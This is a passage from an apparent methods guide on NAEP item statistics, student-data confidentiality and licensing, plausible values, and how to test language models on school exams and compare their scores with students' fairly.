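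It is easy to use the wrong constants, and doing so can shift the result by several points. Item R058803 in grade 8 informational reading has b = −0.79 in the 2019 calibration, which converts to 236 with the correct constants. The 2019 literary constants would give 229, and the 2022 informational constants would give 232.

The result is also a subscale score. The reading score reported in the news is a composite of both subscales, so a model tested only on informational items has no composite score, even if its result falls between 0 and 500.

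Positions on NCES's item maps, which chart questions along the reporting scale, could also be mistaken for b values. According to NCES's *Item Mapping Procedures*, the maps place a multiple-choice item where a student has a 74 percent chance of answering correctly, and a written item where the chance is 65 percent. NCES rejected a 50 percent rule because even odds do not show enough mastery. R080002 reaches 74 percent at θ = 1.03, or about 306 on the informational subscale, 14 points above its converted b. Mixing map positions with converted b values in one analysis would make some items look harder than others only because the two measures define difficulty differently.

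The parameter tables identify each item by an ID, a block and a position in the block. The ID is the safer key for matching parameters to questions, because block names repeat. Block R4 in the 2019 grade 8 table, for example, has entirely different items from block R4 in the 2022 grade 4 table. *NAEPirtparams*, an R package by Lee and Buehler, contains the parameters and constants from 1990 to 2015 and records which items NCES changed or dropped because they did not fit the models. As of August 2026, NCES's own index of reading parameters ended with the 2022 assessment.

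### One item in two grades

A few reading blocks go to both fourth- and eighth-graders, so their items have two sets of parameters. For R058803, NCES gives b = 0.349 for grade 4 in 2022 and b = −0.79 for grade 8 in 2019. These values are on different metrics, so the drop of more than one unit doesn't mean the item became that much easier. Most of the drop occurs because each calibration puts its own average near zero, and the average eighth-grader reads much better than the average fourth-grader.

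The conversion removes most of the gap. For grade 4 in 2022, a mirror of NCES's *Coefficients of Linear Transformation of the Subscales from the Calibrating Scale Units* lists A = 45.35 and B = 214.88 for informational texts. (Anyone reusing these two constants should check them on NCES's own site.)

- Grade 4: 45.35 × 0.349 + 214.88 ≈ 231
- Grade 8: 38.55 × (−0.79) + 266.57 ≈ 236

The results for the two grades agree to within about five points, but by the averaging formula, percent correct for the same item would be about 53 in grade 4 and 83 in grade 8. So far, IRT has separated the item from the students, as intended.

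It works less well for R058801, which converts to 227 in grade 4 and 242 in grade 8. The table below shows all ten items in the block, with differences calculated before rounding.

| Item | Format | Grade 4, 2022 | Grade 8, 2019 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R058801 | Multiple choice | 227 | 242 | +15 |
| R058802 | Multiple choice | 211 | 214 | +2 |
| R058803 | Multiple choice | 231 | 236 | +5 |
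| R058804 | Multiple choice | 231 | 233 | +2 |
| R058805 | Written, right or wrong | 196 | 185 | −11 |
| R058806 | Multiple choice | 269 | 260 | −8 |
| R058807 | Written, partial credit | 241 | 229 | −12 |
| R058808 | Multiple choice | 243 | 232 | −11 |
| R058809 | Multiple choice | 247 | 248 | +1 |
| R058810 | Written, partial credit | 248 | 236 | −13 |

Items that are hard in one grade are generally hard in the other (the two sets of difficulties correlate at 0.89), but an item's two difficulties differ by eight points on average. In *Validity Issues Involved in Cross-Grade Statements About NAEP Results*, Thissen (2012) judges that ten points is roughly right for a year's growth in reading. By that measure, the two calibrations of an item typically differ by most of a school year's growth, and those of R058801 differ by a year and a half of growth.

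Different values of the constants A and B could not fix this, because they only shift and stretch the scale, which never changes the order of the items. R058801 is easier than R058810 in grade 4 and harder in grade 8, so at least one of them must behave differently in the two groups. At a score of 230, the grade 4 parameters give a 78 percent chance of answering R058801 correctly, while the grade 8 parameters give 65 percent. A fourth-grader with that score is a little above average, and an eighth-grader with the same score is in the bottom fifth. It seems plausible that these two students read in different ways.

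All three written items look 11 to 13 points easier in grade 8. Three items are limited evidence, but skipped answers may help explain the difference. In 2022, fourth-graders left about 9 to 10 percent of written answers blank on average, and eighth-graders about 3 to 6 percent. NAEP gives skipped written answers the lowest score, so reluctance to write would make these items look harder in grade 4 than the reading alone would. The difference in years may also contribute, and comparing both grades within one assessment would rule that out.

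A more general explanation is that, according to Thissen, NCES analyzed the grades together only in the base year (1992 for reading) and has since maintained the scale within each grade. He cites the psychometrician Wendy Yen, who likened such a scale to a folding ruler. Each segment is straight, but the ruler can bend at the hinges because the mix of skills a test measures changes from grade to grade. A year's growth lies along one segment, while a comparison of grades 4 and 8 crosses several hinges.

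NCES's guidance on comparing grades is inconsistent. *Interpreting NAEP Reading Results* accepts comparisons of overall national performance across grades but warns that the available information may not support others. *About the NAEP Reading Assessment* rules out comparing scores across grades. The stricter rule matches Yee and Cramer's warning and is better for work with language models. If a model scores 231 on fourth-grade items and 236 on eighth-grade items, the five-point difference could easily come from the choice of items. For mathematics, researchers can't repeat this comparison with recent tests, because NAEP last used blocks shared between grades in 2009.

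### What the numbers leave out

Percent correct and the parameters describe how sampled American students in a given grade and year answered an item at a particular place in the test. The models assume that a student's answer depends only on ability, but NCES acknowledges that answers to some items also depend on the item's position in the booklet.

NCES removes an item from the scale if students who do well on the rest of the test are less likely to get it right than students who do poorly, and the published curves come from the items that remain. This makes sense for a test of students, but it means the curves rise partly because NCES removed items whose curves fell for students. This is one more reason not to assume that the curves hold for language models.

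None of these figures shows why a student chose a wrong answer. If 30 percent of eighth-graders choose the same wrong option, some may have misread the passage, some may not have known a word in the question, and others may have guessed. NCES's analysts also compute the average block score of the students who chose each option, which can help narrow down the reasons. If those who picked a wrong option did well on the rest of the block, the option probably attracts good readers. Finding out why they chose it would require asking students to explain their answers.

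The figures also don't predict how another population would answer. The order of two items reversed between grade 8 and grade 4, even within one country and one testing program. Adults, or students who learned to read in another school system, could differ by more. The floor of the curve may be especially likely to change, because it depends on which wrong options weak readers find attractive. Weak American readers in both grades choose the right answer to R058801 about half the time, but weak readers elsewhere might well prefer one of the wrong options.

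## Student-level data and the limits on its use

NCES publishes totals for each item, average scores for groups of students, and item parameters, but not the student records behind them. A record holds one student's answers to about 30 items, background details such as race and disability status, and often a log of how the student worked through the test on screen. Some comparisons between models and students require these records, but NCES stopped processing requests for them from new researchers in early 2025.

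According to the New Hampshire Department of Education's *Are the data confidential?*, students' names never leave the school, but someone might still work out from the student-level records which schools took part. Once a school is known, a combination of details can identify a student, since a small school may have only one eighth-grade girl who is learning English and has a disability. Researchers who use the records must promise to keep the schools' identities secret, under penalty of fines and jail.

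### The confidentiality laws

The NAEP statute, in the U.S. Code's *Title 20—Education § 9622*, gives the public access to all assessment data except personally identifiable information. The Commissioner for Education Statistics must keep that information and information about individual schools confidential. NCES, the Governing Board and their contractors may not maintain a system of records that contains students' names, birth information or Social Security numbers.

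The statute also forbids federal agents to use NAEP items or data to rank, compare or otherwise evaluate individual students or teachers. This is close to a ban on individual scores, but it applies only to federal agents, so a university researcher who computed a score for each student would not break it. Those scores would be of little use, though, for statistical reasons. The same statute makes it a felony to leak questions, but that charge does not cover leaked student data.

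The main protection for student data is the Education Sciences Reform Act of 2002 (ESRA), which governs NCES's parent agency, the Institute of Education Sciences. The U.S. Code's *20 USC 9573* requires the institute to follow the Privacy Act, two laws on student privacy and its own confidentiality standards whenever it collects, uses or releases data. According to NCES's *NAEP 2026 Parent Guardian Notification* (2025), researchers may use the information only for research, statistics and evaluation, and nobody may disclose it in identifiable form for another purpose unless a law requires it. An NCES employee or contractor who willfully makes such a disclosure faces up to five years in jail, a $250,000 fine, or both.

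Until 2025, NAEP was also covered by the Confidential Information Protection and Statistical Efficiency Act (CIPSEA), which applies to statistical agencies across the government. The act limits use of the data to statistical purposes and has the same maximum penalties, according to *Leadership Conference Comments on National Assessment of Educational Progress*. A May 2025 notice in the Federal Register (2025) announced that NCES had dropped the CIPSEA assurance for the 2026 assessment because of staffing changes, and that ESRA's assurances still applied.

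Turbes (2025), in *Shift from CIPSEA to ESRA for 2026 NAEP?*, asked other users of federal data what difference the shift would make. One of them, Beth Jarosz, pointed out that ESRA lets a judge order the release of data for terrorism cases. Kate Tromble of the Data Quality Campaign found that ESRA's penalties for disclosure resemble CIPSEA's, after first suspecting that it had almost none. The change seems to matter little for someone who wants to use the records with a language model, because both laws prohibit disclosing a student's identity.

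### Licenses in 2026

NCES lends the records to organizations under a restricted-use data license. Researchers can work with a NAEP file through NCES's remote access system or at their own secure site, according to the Standard Application Process, a shared portal for requesting data from 16 federal statistical agencies. Before publishing, they send their results to the Institute of Education Sciences for a disclosure review, which checks that the results reveal nothing about any individual. These reviews once took five to ten business days, but the Institute for Higher Education Policy reported waiting more than five months for one in 2025 (IHEP, 2025).

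An agency normally has 12 weeks to review a request for its data. But NCES asked to pause its reviews in March 2025 because it lacked staff, according to the *Standard Application Process Annual Report for 2025* (2026) from NCSES, the federal center that manages the portal. NCES continued some support for projects it had already approved, including disclosure reviews.

IHEP and a group of education researchers have sued the Department of Education over the pause and other cuts. A federal judge let the suit go ahead in February 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Education Department Fails to Escape Suit Over Research Cuts* (2026). In a brief filed that September, their lawyers at Public Citizen (2026) argue that ESRA requires NCES to give researchers some way to access confidential data. The Department replies that the law sets no deadline for processing applications and does not entitle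 anyone to a license. The two sides agree that NCES has processed no license applications since February 2025. In August 2026 the Department decided to resume processing them, but it set no date.

NCES is not accepting applications and has paused reviews until further notice, according to its *About the Agency* page on the Standard Application Process portal. The page also lists earlier requests for NAEP data, including one from a project on student misconceptions that asked for students' responses to the 2017 and 2019 mathematics tests. A similar new project would have to wait or find a partner who already holds a license. Even with a partner, it would be wise to ask NCES early whether it will add people to an existing license during the pause.

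### Sending records to a commercial model

A licensed researcher who used a commercial model to grade students' written answers, or to predict a student's next answer from earlier ones, would copy the records to the company's computers, where its staff might be able to read them. This would very likely break the license, even if the company promised not to train on the data. NCES's manual for license holders has long required a computer with no network connection, which rules out online models.

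An open-weight model, which anyone can download, could run inside the secure site. Training it on the records would raise a further problem, because the trained model might reproduce some of their text. A reviewer can check a table of results for small groups, but it's much less clear how to check the billions of numbers in a trained model. It would be safer to use the model without training it and take only summary statistics out of the site.

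In a spring 2023 competition, NCES invited teams to automatically score students' written answers to ten NAEP mathematics items. According to Mark Schneider and John Whitmer, then at the Institute of Education Sciences, software and human reviewers first removed personal details from the answers. The institute's *NAEP Math Item Automated Scoring Data Challenge Results* (2023) reports that privacy restrictions still kept teams from using ChatGPT or similar popular models.

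More than a dozen teams took part. The judges compared each program's agreement with a human scorer to the agreement between two human scorers. They measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, which corrects for chance and counts a two-point disagreement four times as heavily as a one-point disagreement. Only one of the ten items proved impossible to score accurately.

All but one of the entries used language models small enough to run locally. A team from the University of Massachusetts Amherst did best with Flan-T5, and a Vanderbilt team used DeBERTa. Cengiz Zopluoglu of the University of Oregon tried 18 models on each item, and a version of RoBERTa adapted to mathematics was the most accurate on four of the items. The one team that did not use a language model did not meet the accuracy standard on any item.

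The privacy rules therefore did not prevent accurate scoring, at least for short mathematics answers. Careful data preparation probably mattered as much as the choice of model. The winning teams corrected spelling, for example, and included what students had entered in other parts of the same question, as human scorers do. Open models are far stronger now than in 2023, so the restriction hinders scoring projects less than it did. It is a much bigger obstacle to studies of commercial models themselves, such as tests of whether a chatbot can predict an individual student's mistakes.

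The judges also checked whether the programs scored some groups of students unfairly. They found no substantial differences in mathematics, but an earlier reading competition had revealed bias in the scoring of English learners on some items. This check requires each student's answer and background, so published totals are not enough.

### How NCES makes plausible values

Even a researcher with every record would not find a score for each student, because students answer too few items, as NCES's *Estimation of Population and Student Group Distributions* confirms. Each record instead contains plausible values, which NCES creates in four steps:

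1. It estimates the item parameters from all students' answers, without using any background information.
2. It fits a regression that predicts ability from background variables: θ = Γ′y + ε. Here y holds a student's background variables, Γ holds their weights, and ε is the part of ability that they don't predict. It has a normal distribution with variance Σ.
3. For each student, it combines the prediction with the student's answers, x. The probability of each ability level is proportional to P(x | θ) × p(θ | y), the chance of those answers at that ability multiplied by the chance of that ability given the student's background.
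4. It draws 20 values at random from the resulting distribution and saves them in the record.

To estimate a group's average, an analyst computes the weighted average 20 times, once with each set of draws, and takes the mean of the 20 results. The error variance is the usual sampling variance plus 1.05 times the variance among the 20 results. The second term reflects uncertainty about each student's ability, and the factor of 1.05 (1 + 1/20) corrects for using only 20 draws.

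NCES saves random draws for each student instead of a single best estimate because best estimates give the wrong spread. Suppose true abilities have a standard deviation of 1 and each student's answers measure ability with a standard error of 0.4. Estimates based on the answers alone would have a standard deviation of about 1.08 because of measurement error. Using the most likely value given both the answers and the population would pull estimates toward the average and reduce the standard deviation to 0.93. Random draws would have the correct standard deviation of 1.

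The choice of method affects published results. If 6.7 percent of students are truly below a cutoff of θ = −1.5, estimates from the answers alone would give 8.2 percent, and the cautious estimates 5.3 percent. Since NAEP exists to report figures like this one, it makes sense to use a method that is accurate for the group, even though it makes each student's value noisier.

### Why there is no student score to compare with

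Suppose two students give identical answers, which yield an ability estimate of 0.5 with a standard error of 0.4. From their backgrounds, the regression predicts 0.6 for the first student and −0.4 for the second, with a standard error of 0.8 for each prediction. Weighting the two sources by their precision gives the first student's distribution a mean of 0.52 and the second's a mean of 0.32. With the 2019 constants for grade 8 informational reading, that gap is about eight points on the reporting scale.

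A teacher could hardly justify such a difference on a report card, but it is correct for estimating group averages, because students from the second group who do well on a short test are somewhat more likely to have been lucky. Each distribution is also wide, with a standard deviation of about 14 points, so two draws for the same student could easily differ by 20 points. Averaging the 20 draws would remove that noise, but it would leave the effect of background and bring back the problem with the spread.

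Plausible values also have limits when used to compare groups. According to NCES's *Using Population-Structure Model Parameters to Create Plausible Values*, they work as long as the regression adequately represents the groups in question. If an analyst compares chess players with other students and the regression has no variable for chess, the plausible values will understate the gap between the two groups.

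A language model has no parents' education or school location to put into the regression, so it can't have a plausible value in NAEP's sense. A researcher can still estimate its ability from its answers, and the estimate will be precise if the model answers hundreds of items. But that estimate can be compared only with NAEP's estimated distribution for the nation or a group, because NAEP has no individual student scores. A claim that a model scored "higher than 80 percent of eighth-graders" can therefore mean only that its estimate lies above the 80th percentile of that distribution.

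### What the totals cannot show

Totals don't show which students got which items right. If 60 percent of students answer each of two items correctly, anywhere from 20 to 60 percent could answer both correctly. The correlation between the items would be negative at the low end and perfect at the high end, so researchers can't compute it from totals. They also can't use totals to check whether items that are correlated for students are also correlated for models.

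Published option percentages show how common each mistake is on an item, but not whether the same students make related mistakes on other items. With student-level records, a researcher could count how many students share a model's mix of right and wrong answers, or test whether students who make a certain mistake with fractions on one item repeat it on another.

Researchers also can't recalibrate the items from percent correct alone, because one percentage per item can't determine three parameters: discrimination (a), difficulty (b) and guessing (c). Item R080002, with a = 1.11, b = 0.66 and c = 0.22, has an expected percent correct of 46 when average ability is zero. An item with a = 1, b = 0.14 and c = 0 would have the same percentage. NCES publishes item parameters, but only for the groups and the statistical model it chose. A researcher who wanted to calibrate students and language models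 together, or allow for two kinds of mathematical ability, would need the students' original answers.

Researchers also cannot use totals to run person-level tests for differential item functioning (DIF). These tests compare test takers of equal ability, so they require each student's answer to the item and some measure of that student's ability.

Simulated data can't replace the missing records. Researchers can generate answers for 10,000 imaginary students by drawing abilities from a normal distribution and applying the published parameters. Those answers follow NCES's model exactly, so they can't show where real students depart from it.

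One remedy would be to keep the records inside the secure site. For each pair of released items that some students took together, a license holder could count how many students got both right, only one right, or neither. With thousands of students per pair, these counts should pose little privacy risk. Once the counts passed disclosure review, anyone could use them with any model, including commercial ones.

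### Student records that are open to everyone

Researchers who need individual answers now can use the public sample that comes with NCES's *NAEP Primer*. It contains the answers and plausible values of about 17,600 eighth-graders who took the 2005 mathematics test. NCES made the sample to teach people how to use the restricted files, and it is good for practicing a NAEP analysis before applying for a license. However, it covers only one subject and grade, and the data are old. A model can be tested only on the items in the sample that NCES has released.

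Two international tests publish much more. The Programme for International Student Assessment (PISA) tests 15-year-olds in dozens of countries, and the Trends in International Mathematics and Science Study (TIMSS) tests fourth- and eighth-graders. Both include American students and put students' answers to individual items online. TIMSS is the closer substitute for NAEP, which also tests those two grades. Like NAEP, both tests give each student only part of the item pool and use plausible values, so they don't offer valid individual scores. They also keep many questions secret, so researchers can show a model far fewer items than they have student answers for.

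Brazil's national high school exam, the Exame Nacional do Ensino Médio (ENEM), is different because students use their scores to apply to university. Every candidate answers 180 multiple-choice questions, 45 in each of four areas, and the government publishes the exam papers along with anonymous records of candidates' answers and scores. In a given sitting, nearly all candidates answer the same questions, so the table of answers has few gaps. Researchers can therefore compare a model's score and pattern of answers with those of millions of individuals.

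| Data | What it permits | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| *NAEP Primer* | Item correlations and practice calibrations on NAEP's own design | One test from 2005; only some items are public |
| PISA | Calibration and DIF tests across countries | Few public questions; no individual scores |
| TIMSS | The same, for grades 4 and 8 | Many secret questions; no individual scores |
| ENEM | Comparison with individual scores and full answer patterns | Questions in Portuguese; older, self-selected candidates; heavy exposure online |

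ENEM looks like the best choice for a study of answer patterns, provided the model handles Portuguese well. However, its candidates are not a sample of all Brazilian teenagers, and exam-preparation websites widely reprint its questions and answers. A sensible plan would be to develop a method on ENEM records and then apply as much of it as possible to NAEP's published statistics, though the results for Brazilian candidates would not apply to American eighth-graders.

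### Should NCES release more for AI research?

In *The Nation's Report Card Could Be Education's Data Gold Mine*, Schneider and Whitmer (2023) made the case for wider release from inside the government. They argued that NAEP holds hundreds of thousands of examples of student work, linked to details about the students and their schools. Researchers could use them to classify misconceptions, find items whose wording confuses certain groups, and fine-tune language models trained on little student writing. Taxpayers have already paid for the data through a program that costs nearly $200 million a year.

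Those who propose releasing individual NAEP records consider the privacy risk low because schools remove identifying information before the data leave the building, and because NAEP reports only group results. The second reason is weak, since the proposal is to release individual records. They concede that written answers are harder to protect. A student may go off topic and mention a relative's name, town and arrest, and someone has to find and delete that. They also propose release to "qualified researchers", which is much narrower than putting the files online.

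The Leadership Conference, a coalition of more than 240 civil rights organizations, argued for stronger protection in its comments on the 2026 assessment. It objected to the loss of the CIPSEA assurance, not to AI research, and it wants detailed results by race, disability and language. But it argued that weaker guarantees erode trust in the confidentiality of student data. NAEP needs that trust because participation is voluntary for students, and parents can excuse a child for any reason. If worried parents did so more often in some communities than in others, the sample would become less representative and every published statistic less reliable.

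Releasing students' written answers for AI training would also add to contamination, because an answer often repeats enough of the question to reveal it. This would be a serious problem for items that NCES plans to reuse.

The two sides are arguing partly about different data. Essays linked to school and family details carry real risks, so requiring a license and a secure site seems right. The case looks strong for releasing multiple-choice answers to retired items with no background information beyond the grade. These would reveal very little about anyone, but researchers could still use them to calculate item correlations, study answer patterns and run new calibrations. PISA and TIMSS already publish more than this.

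However, NCES would need people to prepare the files. In *Comment of Agora Education Research on the NCES Request for Information*, Grim (2026) reports a survey of staff who had left NCES since late 2024, which 71 of 91 answered. More than two-thirds said their expertise had been unique or nearly unique within the agency, often with no colleague to take over their work. More than four in ten would return to a rebuilt NCES, though Grim expects that share to fall as former staff commit to other jobs.

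## Giving the questions to a model and comparing its score with students'

A researcher who has the questions and the students' results must still decide how to test the model. Papers often describe this step in only a paragraph or two, but a single choice, such as how long the model may reason or how to count a question it declines to answer, can change its score by 15 points or more.

### Prompts and the order of options

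In *Evaluating chatGPT-4 and chatGPT-4o*, a study of 97 NAEP mathematics questions, Wei (2024) told each model to imagine that it was one of the top math students taking a test and to explain its reasoning. Scores from this prompt, which is meant to elicit the model's best performance, are not comparable with scores from the average-student prompt of Srivatsa and colleagues, which tests how well the model plays a role. Asking for an explanation also matters, because models of that generation usually did better at arithmetic when they wrote out the steps.

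Using the same prompt for every model may make the comparison unfair, because the wording may suit some models better than others. *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?* (2026) describes an experiment in which several versions of GPT simulated students' answers to science and reading questions, and each version generally needed its own prompt. Tuning a prompt on the test questions would inflate the score, so a researcher can set aside some released items, tune each model's prompt on those, and keep the prompts fixed during the test.

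The prompt also has to produce an answer that a program can read. Pyeon, Heo and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models on the 2026 Korean CSAT Mathematics Exam*, tested 24 models on the mathematics section of South Korea's university entrance exam, the College Scholastic Ability Test (CSAT). They told each model to put its final answer in a box on the last line, and their grading program read only the last box. A model that solves a problem but ignores the format gets no credit under such a rule, so it's worth reading a sample of the answers marked wrong.

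Option order can matter when a model is unsure. Suppose a model knows the answers to 80 of 100 four-option items and picks B on the rest. If B is correct on 8 of those 20 items, the model scores 88, and if B is correct on only 2, it scores 82. Rotating the options, as Säuberli and colleagues did, would give it 5 of the 20 on average, for a score of 85. But students saw only one order, and some options, such as numbers listed from smallest to largest, look odd in any other.

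### Text, images and missing figures

Pyeon and colleagues gave the Korean problems to models in three forms: typed text alone, a picture of the whole problem, and typed text with a picture of any figure. Models did consistently better with text than with pictures of the whole problem, even though 8 of the 46 problems had figures that the text-only version left out. Having to read formulas from a picture apparently lowered the models' scores more than missing a few diagrams did.

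Students rarely have trouble reading printed symbols, so typing out the formulas for a model removes a difficulty the test was never meant to measure. Interpreting a diagram, however, is often part of the task. For NAEP, the closest match to what students saw would therefore be typed text plus the original figure.

The newest models still make mistakes with images. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many mugs in a photo have no steam rising from them. Visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the remaining wrong answers, and extra reasoning time helped far less with visual perception than with text. A score on text-only NAEP items therefore leaves out the kind of question a current model is most likely to get wrong.

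### Tools and reasoning effort

Many models now let the user set how much they reason before answering. Pyeon and colleagues ran GPT-5 at four levels of effort, from minimal to high, and its score ranged from 82.6 (38 of 46 questions correct) to 100 (all 46). The extra effort used four to five times as many tokens, the chunks of text by which companies bill for a model's use. The eight extra correct answers are too many to put down to luck, since a split of eight to none would arise by chance less than once in a hundred tries. GPT-5's score on this exam is therefore hard to interpret without the effort setting.

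Tools raise a similar problem. *It takes only minutes for AI tool to ace all English, math* (Jung, 2026) describes a newspaper's test of the following year's Korean exam, in which Claude Opus 5.5 used Python code on two probability questions to list every possible case and check its answers. Students can't do that in an exam hall. NAEP gives students a calculator on only some mathematics blocks, so a researcher who wants to match their conditions could allow a simple calculator on the same blocks and switch off code and web search. Someone who only wants to know what the model can do might reasonably leave the tools on, but the comparison with students would then be looser.

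### One answer or several

A model can give different answers to the same question on different tries. Suppose it has a 70 percent chance of being right each time. Over five tries, it has a 99.8 percent chance of being right at least once, an 84 percent chance of being right at least three times, and a 17 percent chance of being right every time. A researcher could report any of these figures as accuracy. Students get one try, so the fairest comparison is with the model's average over tries, which stays at 70 percent.

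In tests by Kelly and colleagues, the five best models answered 96 to 98 percent of questions correctly on single tries. Their average fell to 85.8 percent under the stricter standard, which required a model to succeed every time across repeated tries and four closely related versions of a question.

Pyeon and colleagues instead set the temperature, which controls randomness, to zero so that each model would give nearly the same answer every time. This makes the study easier to repeat, but the results don't show when a model was almost as likely to give a different answer.

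### Blanks and written answers

In the newspaper's test, the free version of ChatGPT got 32 of 46 mathematics questions right and 2 wrong, and marked the other 12 as unconfirmed. Its score is 70 percent if the 12 count as wrong and 94 percent if they are left out. NAEP's percent correct counts a skipped question as wrong, so the 70 percent figure is the one to compare with students' results. Zhai and colleagues instead treated a model's request for more information as missing data, which probably made the models look somewhat better.

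Written answers need a grader, who may be swayed by fluent prose or by knowing that a machine wrote it. In *广东高考放榜，大模型“高考全科”测评*, the Chinese newspaper Yangcheng Evening News (羊城晚报, 2026) gave eight models that year's gaokao, the national college entrance exam. Two experienced teachers graded the written answers without knowing which model had produced them. The best essay got 57 points and the worst 53. The deductions on the best essay included one point for its length. In mathematics, some models reached the right answer by methods outside the school syllabus, which can lose marks for the working.

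A researcher can check the graders by mixing sample student answers from NAEP's Questions Tool with the model's answers, hiding the source, and seeing whether the graders reproduce the students' official scores. If they score the student answers a quarter of a point too high, they are probably scoring the model's answers too high as well.

Scoring also needs a rule for partial credit, and the rule should be the same for the model and the students. If only full credit counts as correct on a two-point question, a model that usually earns one point can appear to fail every time.

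### Results from the GPT-4 period

The studies that compare models directly with NAEP students mostly tested models from 2022 to 2024. They are useful now mainly for their methods.

Zhai and colleagues gave science questions from 2019 to ChatGPT (then based on GPT-3.5) and GPT-4 to find out whether questions that demand more thought from students are also harder for models. Three experts gave each task two ratings and multiplied them. The first ran from 1, for recalling a fact, to 4, for doing science without guidance. The second counted how many of three things the task combined: scientific content, scientific practices, and concepts that cut across the sciences. For example, a guided task (level 3) that combined all three scored 9.

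The raters' agreement was 0.978, where 1 is perfect, but this figure describes the average of three raters, and the paper's degrees of freedom imply that it comes from only six items. Because the raters then divided the items among themselves, the figure for a single rater is more relevant. It is 0.936, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.76 to 0.99. The coding also seems inconsistent, since the text puts the rubber-band question at level 4 but no fourth-grade item in the table of codes is above level 3.

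In every grade, the average ability of the students who answered correctly rose with the demand rating (rank correlations of 0.51 to 0.60). In grade 4, the models' scores fell as demand rose (correlations of −0.68 for ChatGPT and −0.60 for GPT-4), but the declines in grades 8 and 12 were not statistically significant. Zhai and colleagues conclude that the models were not sensitive to demand in the higher grades. That conclusion is hard to draw from fewer than 20 items per grade. GPT-4's correlation in grade 8 was −0.42, with an interval from −0.70 to −0.01, so the decline could be as steep as the one in grade 4.

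Kaya and Yavuz (2025), in *Can Generative AI and ChatGPT Break Human Supremacy in Mathematics*, repeated the design with 60 mathematics questions, 20 per grade, and found significant declines in grades 4 and 8 but not in grade 12. They dropped questions with visuals, saying the models could not process them, although GPT-4o could read images. Their statistics should also be read with caution because the confidence interval for one fourth-grade correlation, 0.661 to 0.668, is far too narrow for 20 items.

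Both studies estimated the share of students that a model outperformed on each item. If a share *a* of students got the item right and the model did too, they placed it in the middle of the successful students, ahead of 1 − *a*/2 of all students. If the model got it wrong, they placed it in the middle of the unsuccessful ones, ahead of (1 − *a*)/2. They then took the median over items:

| Study and model | Grade 4 | Grade 8 | Grade 12 |
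|---|---|---|---|
| Zhai and colleagues, ChatGPT | 83% | 70% | 81% |
| Zhai and colleagues, GPT-4 | 74% | 71% | 81% |
| Kaya and Yavuz, GPT-4 | 70% | 76% | 75% |
| Kaya and Yavuz, GPT-4o | 74% | 80% | 80% |

These medians do not support the claim that the models outperformed most students. A correct answer gives a placement of at least 50 percent and a wrong one at most 50 percent, so any test taker who gets more than half the items right will have a median of 50 percent or higher. If 60 percent of students answer each item correctly, an average student gets 60 percent of the items right, with a placement of 70 percent on those and 20 percent on the rest. The median is 70 percent, so by this method the average student outperforms 70 percent of students, the same result as for a test taker who answers every item correctly.

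Taking the mean instead of the median would put the average student at 50 percent, as it should. A test taker who answered every item correctly would still be at only 70 percent, though almost no student does that, because the method treats each item separately and can't account for how much harder it is to answer many items correctly than one.

Wei reports plain percentages, which are easier to interpret. The 97 questions were all those released from the 2022 tests in grades 4 and 8 (30 each) and 37 older ones from grade 12. GPT-4 got 70 percent right and GPT-4o got 76 percent, a difference that was not statistically significant. Both beat the students' average in every grade and content area, but by less in geometry and measurement. The odds of a correct answer in geometry were 0.18 times those in algebra, other things being equal. At that ratio, a model that got 90 percent of algebra questions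 right would get about 62 percent right in geometry.

Kaya and Yavuz's 40 questions for grades 4 and 8 come from the same 2022 release as Wei's, so Wei's set should include all of them. The two studies are therefore not independent evidence about mathematics.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which runs PISA, made a similar comparison with 15-year-olds. According to its *Putting AI to the test* (2023), students answered 51 percent of a set of mathematics tasks correctly on average, compared with 35 percent for GPT-3.5 and 40 percent for GPT-4. The OECD's *Artificial intelligence and education and skills* reports that both models outscored students in reading and science. GPT-3.5 scored 73 percent in reading and 66 percent in science, and GPT-4 scored 85 percent in reading and 84 percent in science.

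The OECD's published figures do not all agree. Schleicher, in *ChatGPT and PISA*, an article from the organization's education directorate, reports a rise in mathematics from 28 to 46 percent. That is a gain of 18 points, compared with 5 in the other OECD figure, though both apparently come from the same project. Differences in task selection or prompting might explain the gap, and either could easily affect scores more than the change of model.

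### School exams in 2025 and 2026

Newer models answer nearly every question correctly, often on harder exams than NAEP. In *Alvorada-Bench* (2025), OpenAI's o3 scored 100 percent in languages and at least 94 percent in every other area of Brazil's 2024 ENEM. All 20 models beat the average score of more than 4 million candidates in languages, humanities and natural sciences. The weakest model, GPT-4.1 Nano, scored below the candidates' average only in mathematics.

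Pyeon and colleagues typed up the Korean exam of November 2025 within two hours of its release, so no model could have trained on it. GPT-5 models got perfect scores with some combinations of language and format, and Grok 4, Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored above 97. The small open model gpt-oss-20B scored 95.7, which matches 44 correct answers out of 46, for about one cent. In June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 and iFlytek's Spark X2 tied for first in the Yangcheng Evening News test, with 708 of 750 points in the physics track. That score would put them among the top students in Guangdong province, whose exact scores the authorities withhold.

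In Jung's informal test using the November 2026 Korean exam, Claude Opus 5.5 answered all 74 reading and mathematics questions correctly. Perplexity's free version got 71, with one wrong answer and two blanks on questions that required reading a graph or chart. Tool use varied between models, and a model with web search could in principle have found the official answers, which were already public.

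Since even a small open model got most of NAEP's mathematics items right, the strongest models of late 2026 would very likely answer almost all the text-only ones correctly. Faulty answer keys and unreadable formulas can cause a large share of the few remaining errors, so the individual mistakes are more informative than the total score.

### How little 54 items can show

A model's percent correct has a margin of error, because a different set of similar questions would have given a different result. For a share *p* correct on *n* items, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), and the 95 percent confidence interval extends about two standard errors each way. (For small tests or scores near 100 percent, the Wilson interval is more accurate, and the figures for single models below use it.)

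Suppose models A and B each answer 54 items, as many as Zhai and colleagues collected. A gets 43 right and B gets 38:

- A: 80 percent, with an interval from 67 to 88 percent
- B: 70 percent, with an interval from 57 to 81 percent

Because both models answered the same items, they should be compared item by item, and overlapping intervals do not settle whether one is better. Suppose A alone got 9 items right, B alone got 4, and the two were both right or both wrong on the other 41. Only the 13 items on which they differed help to separate the models. If the models were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 9 to 4 would arise by chance about 27 percent of the time. The interval for the difference in their scores runs from about 4 points in B's favor to 22 points in A's favor.

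If the rates of success and disagreement stayed the same, the interval would exclude zero only with about 105 items or more. A study would need about 210 items for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. NAEP has released enough mathematics items for this, but a single year's science release is too small.

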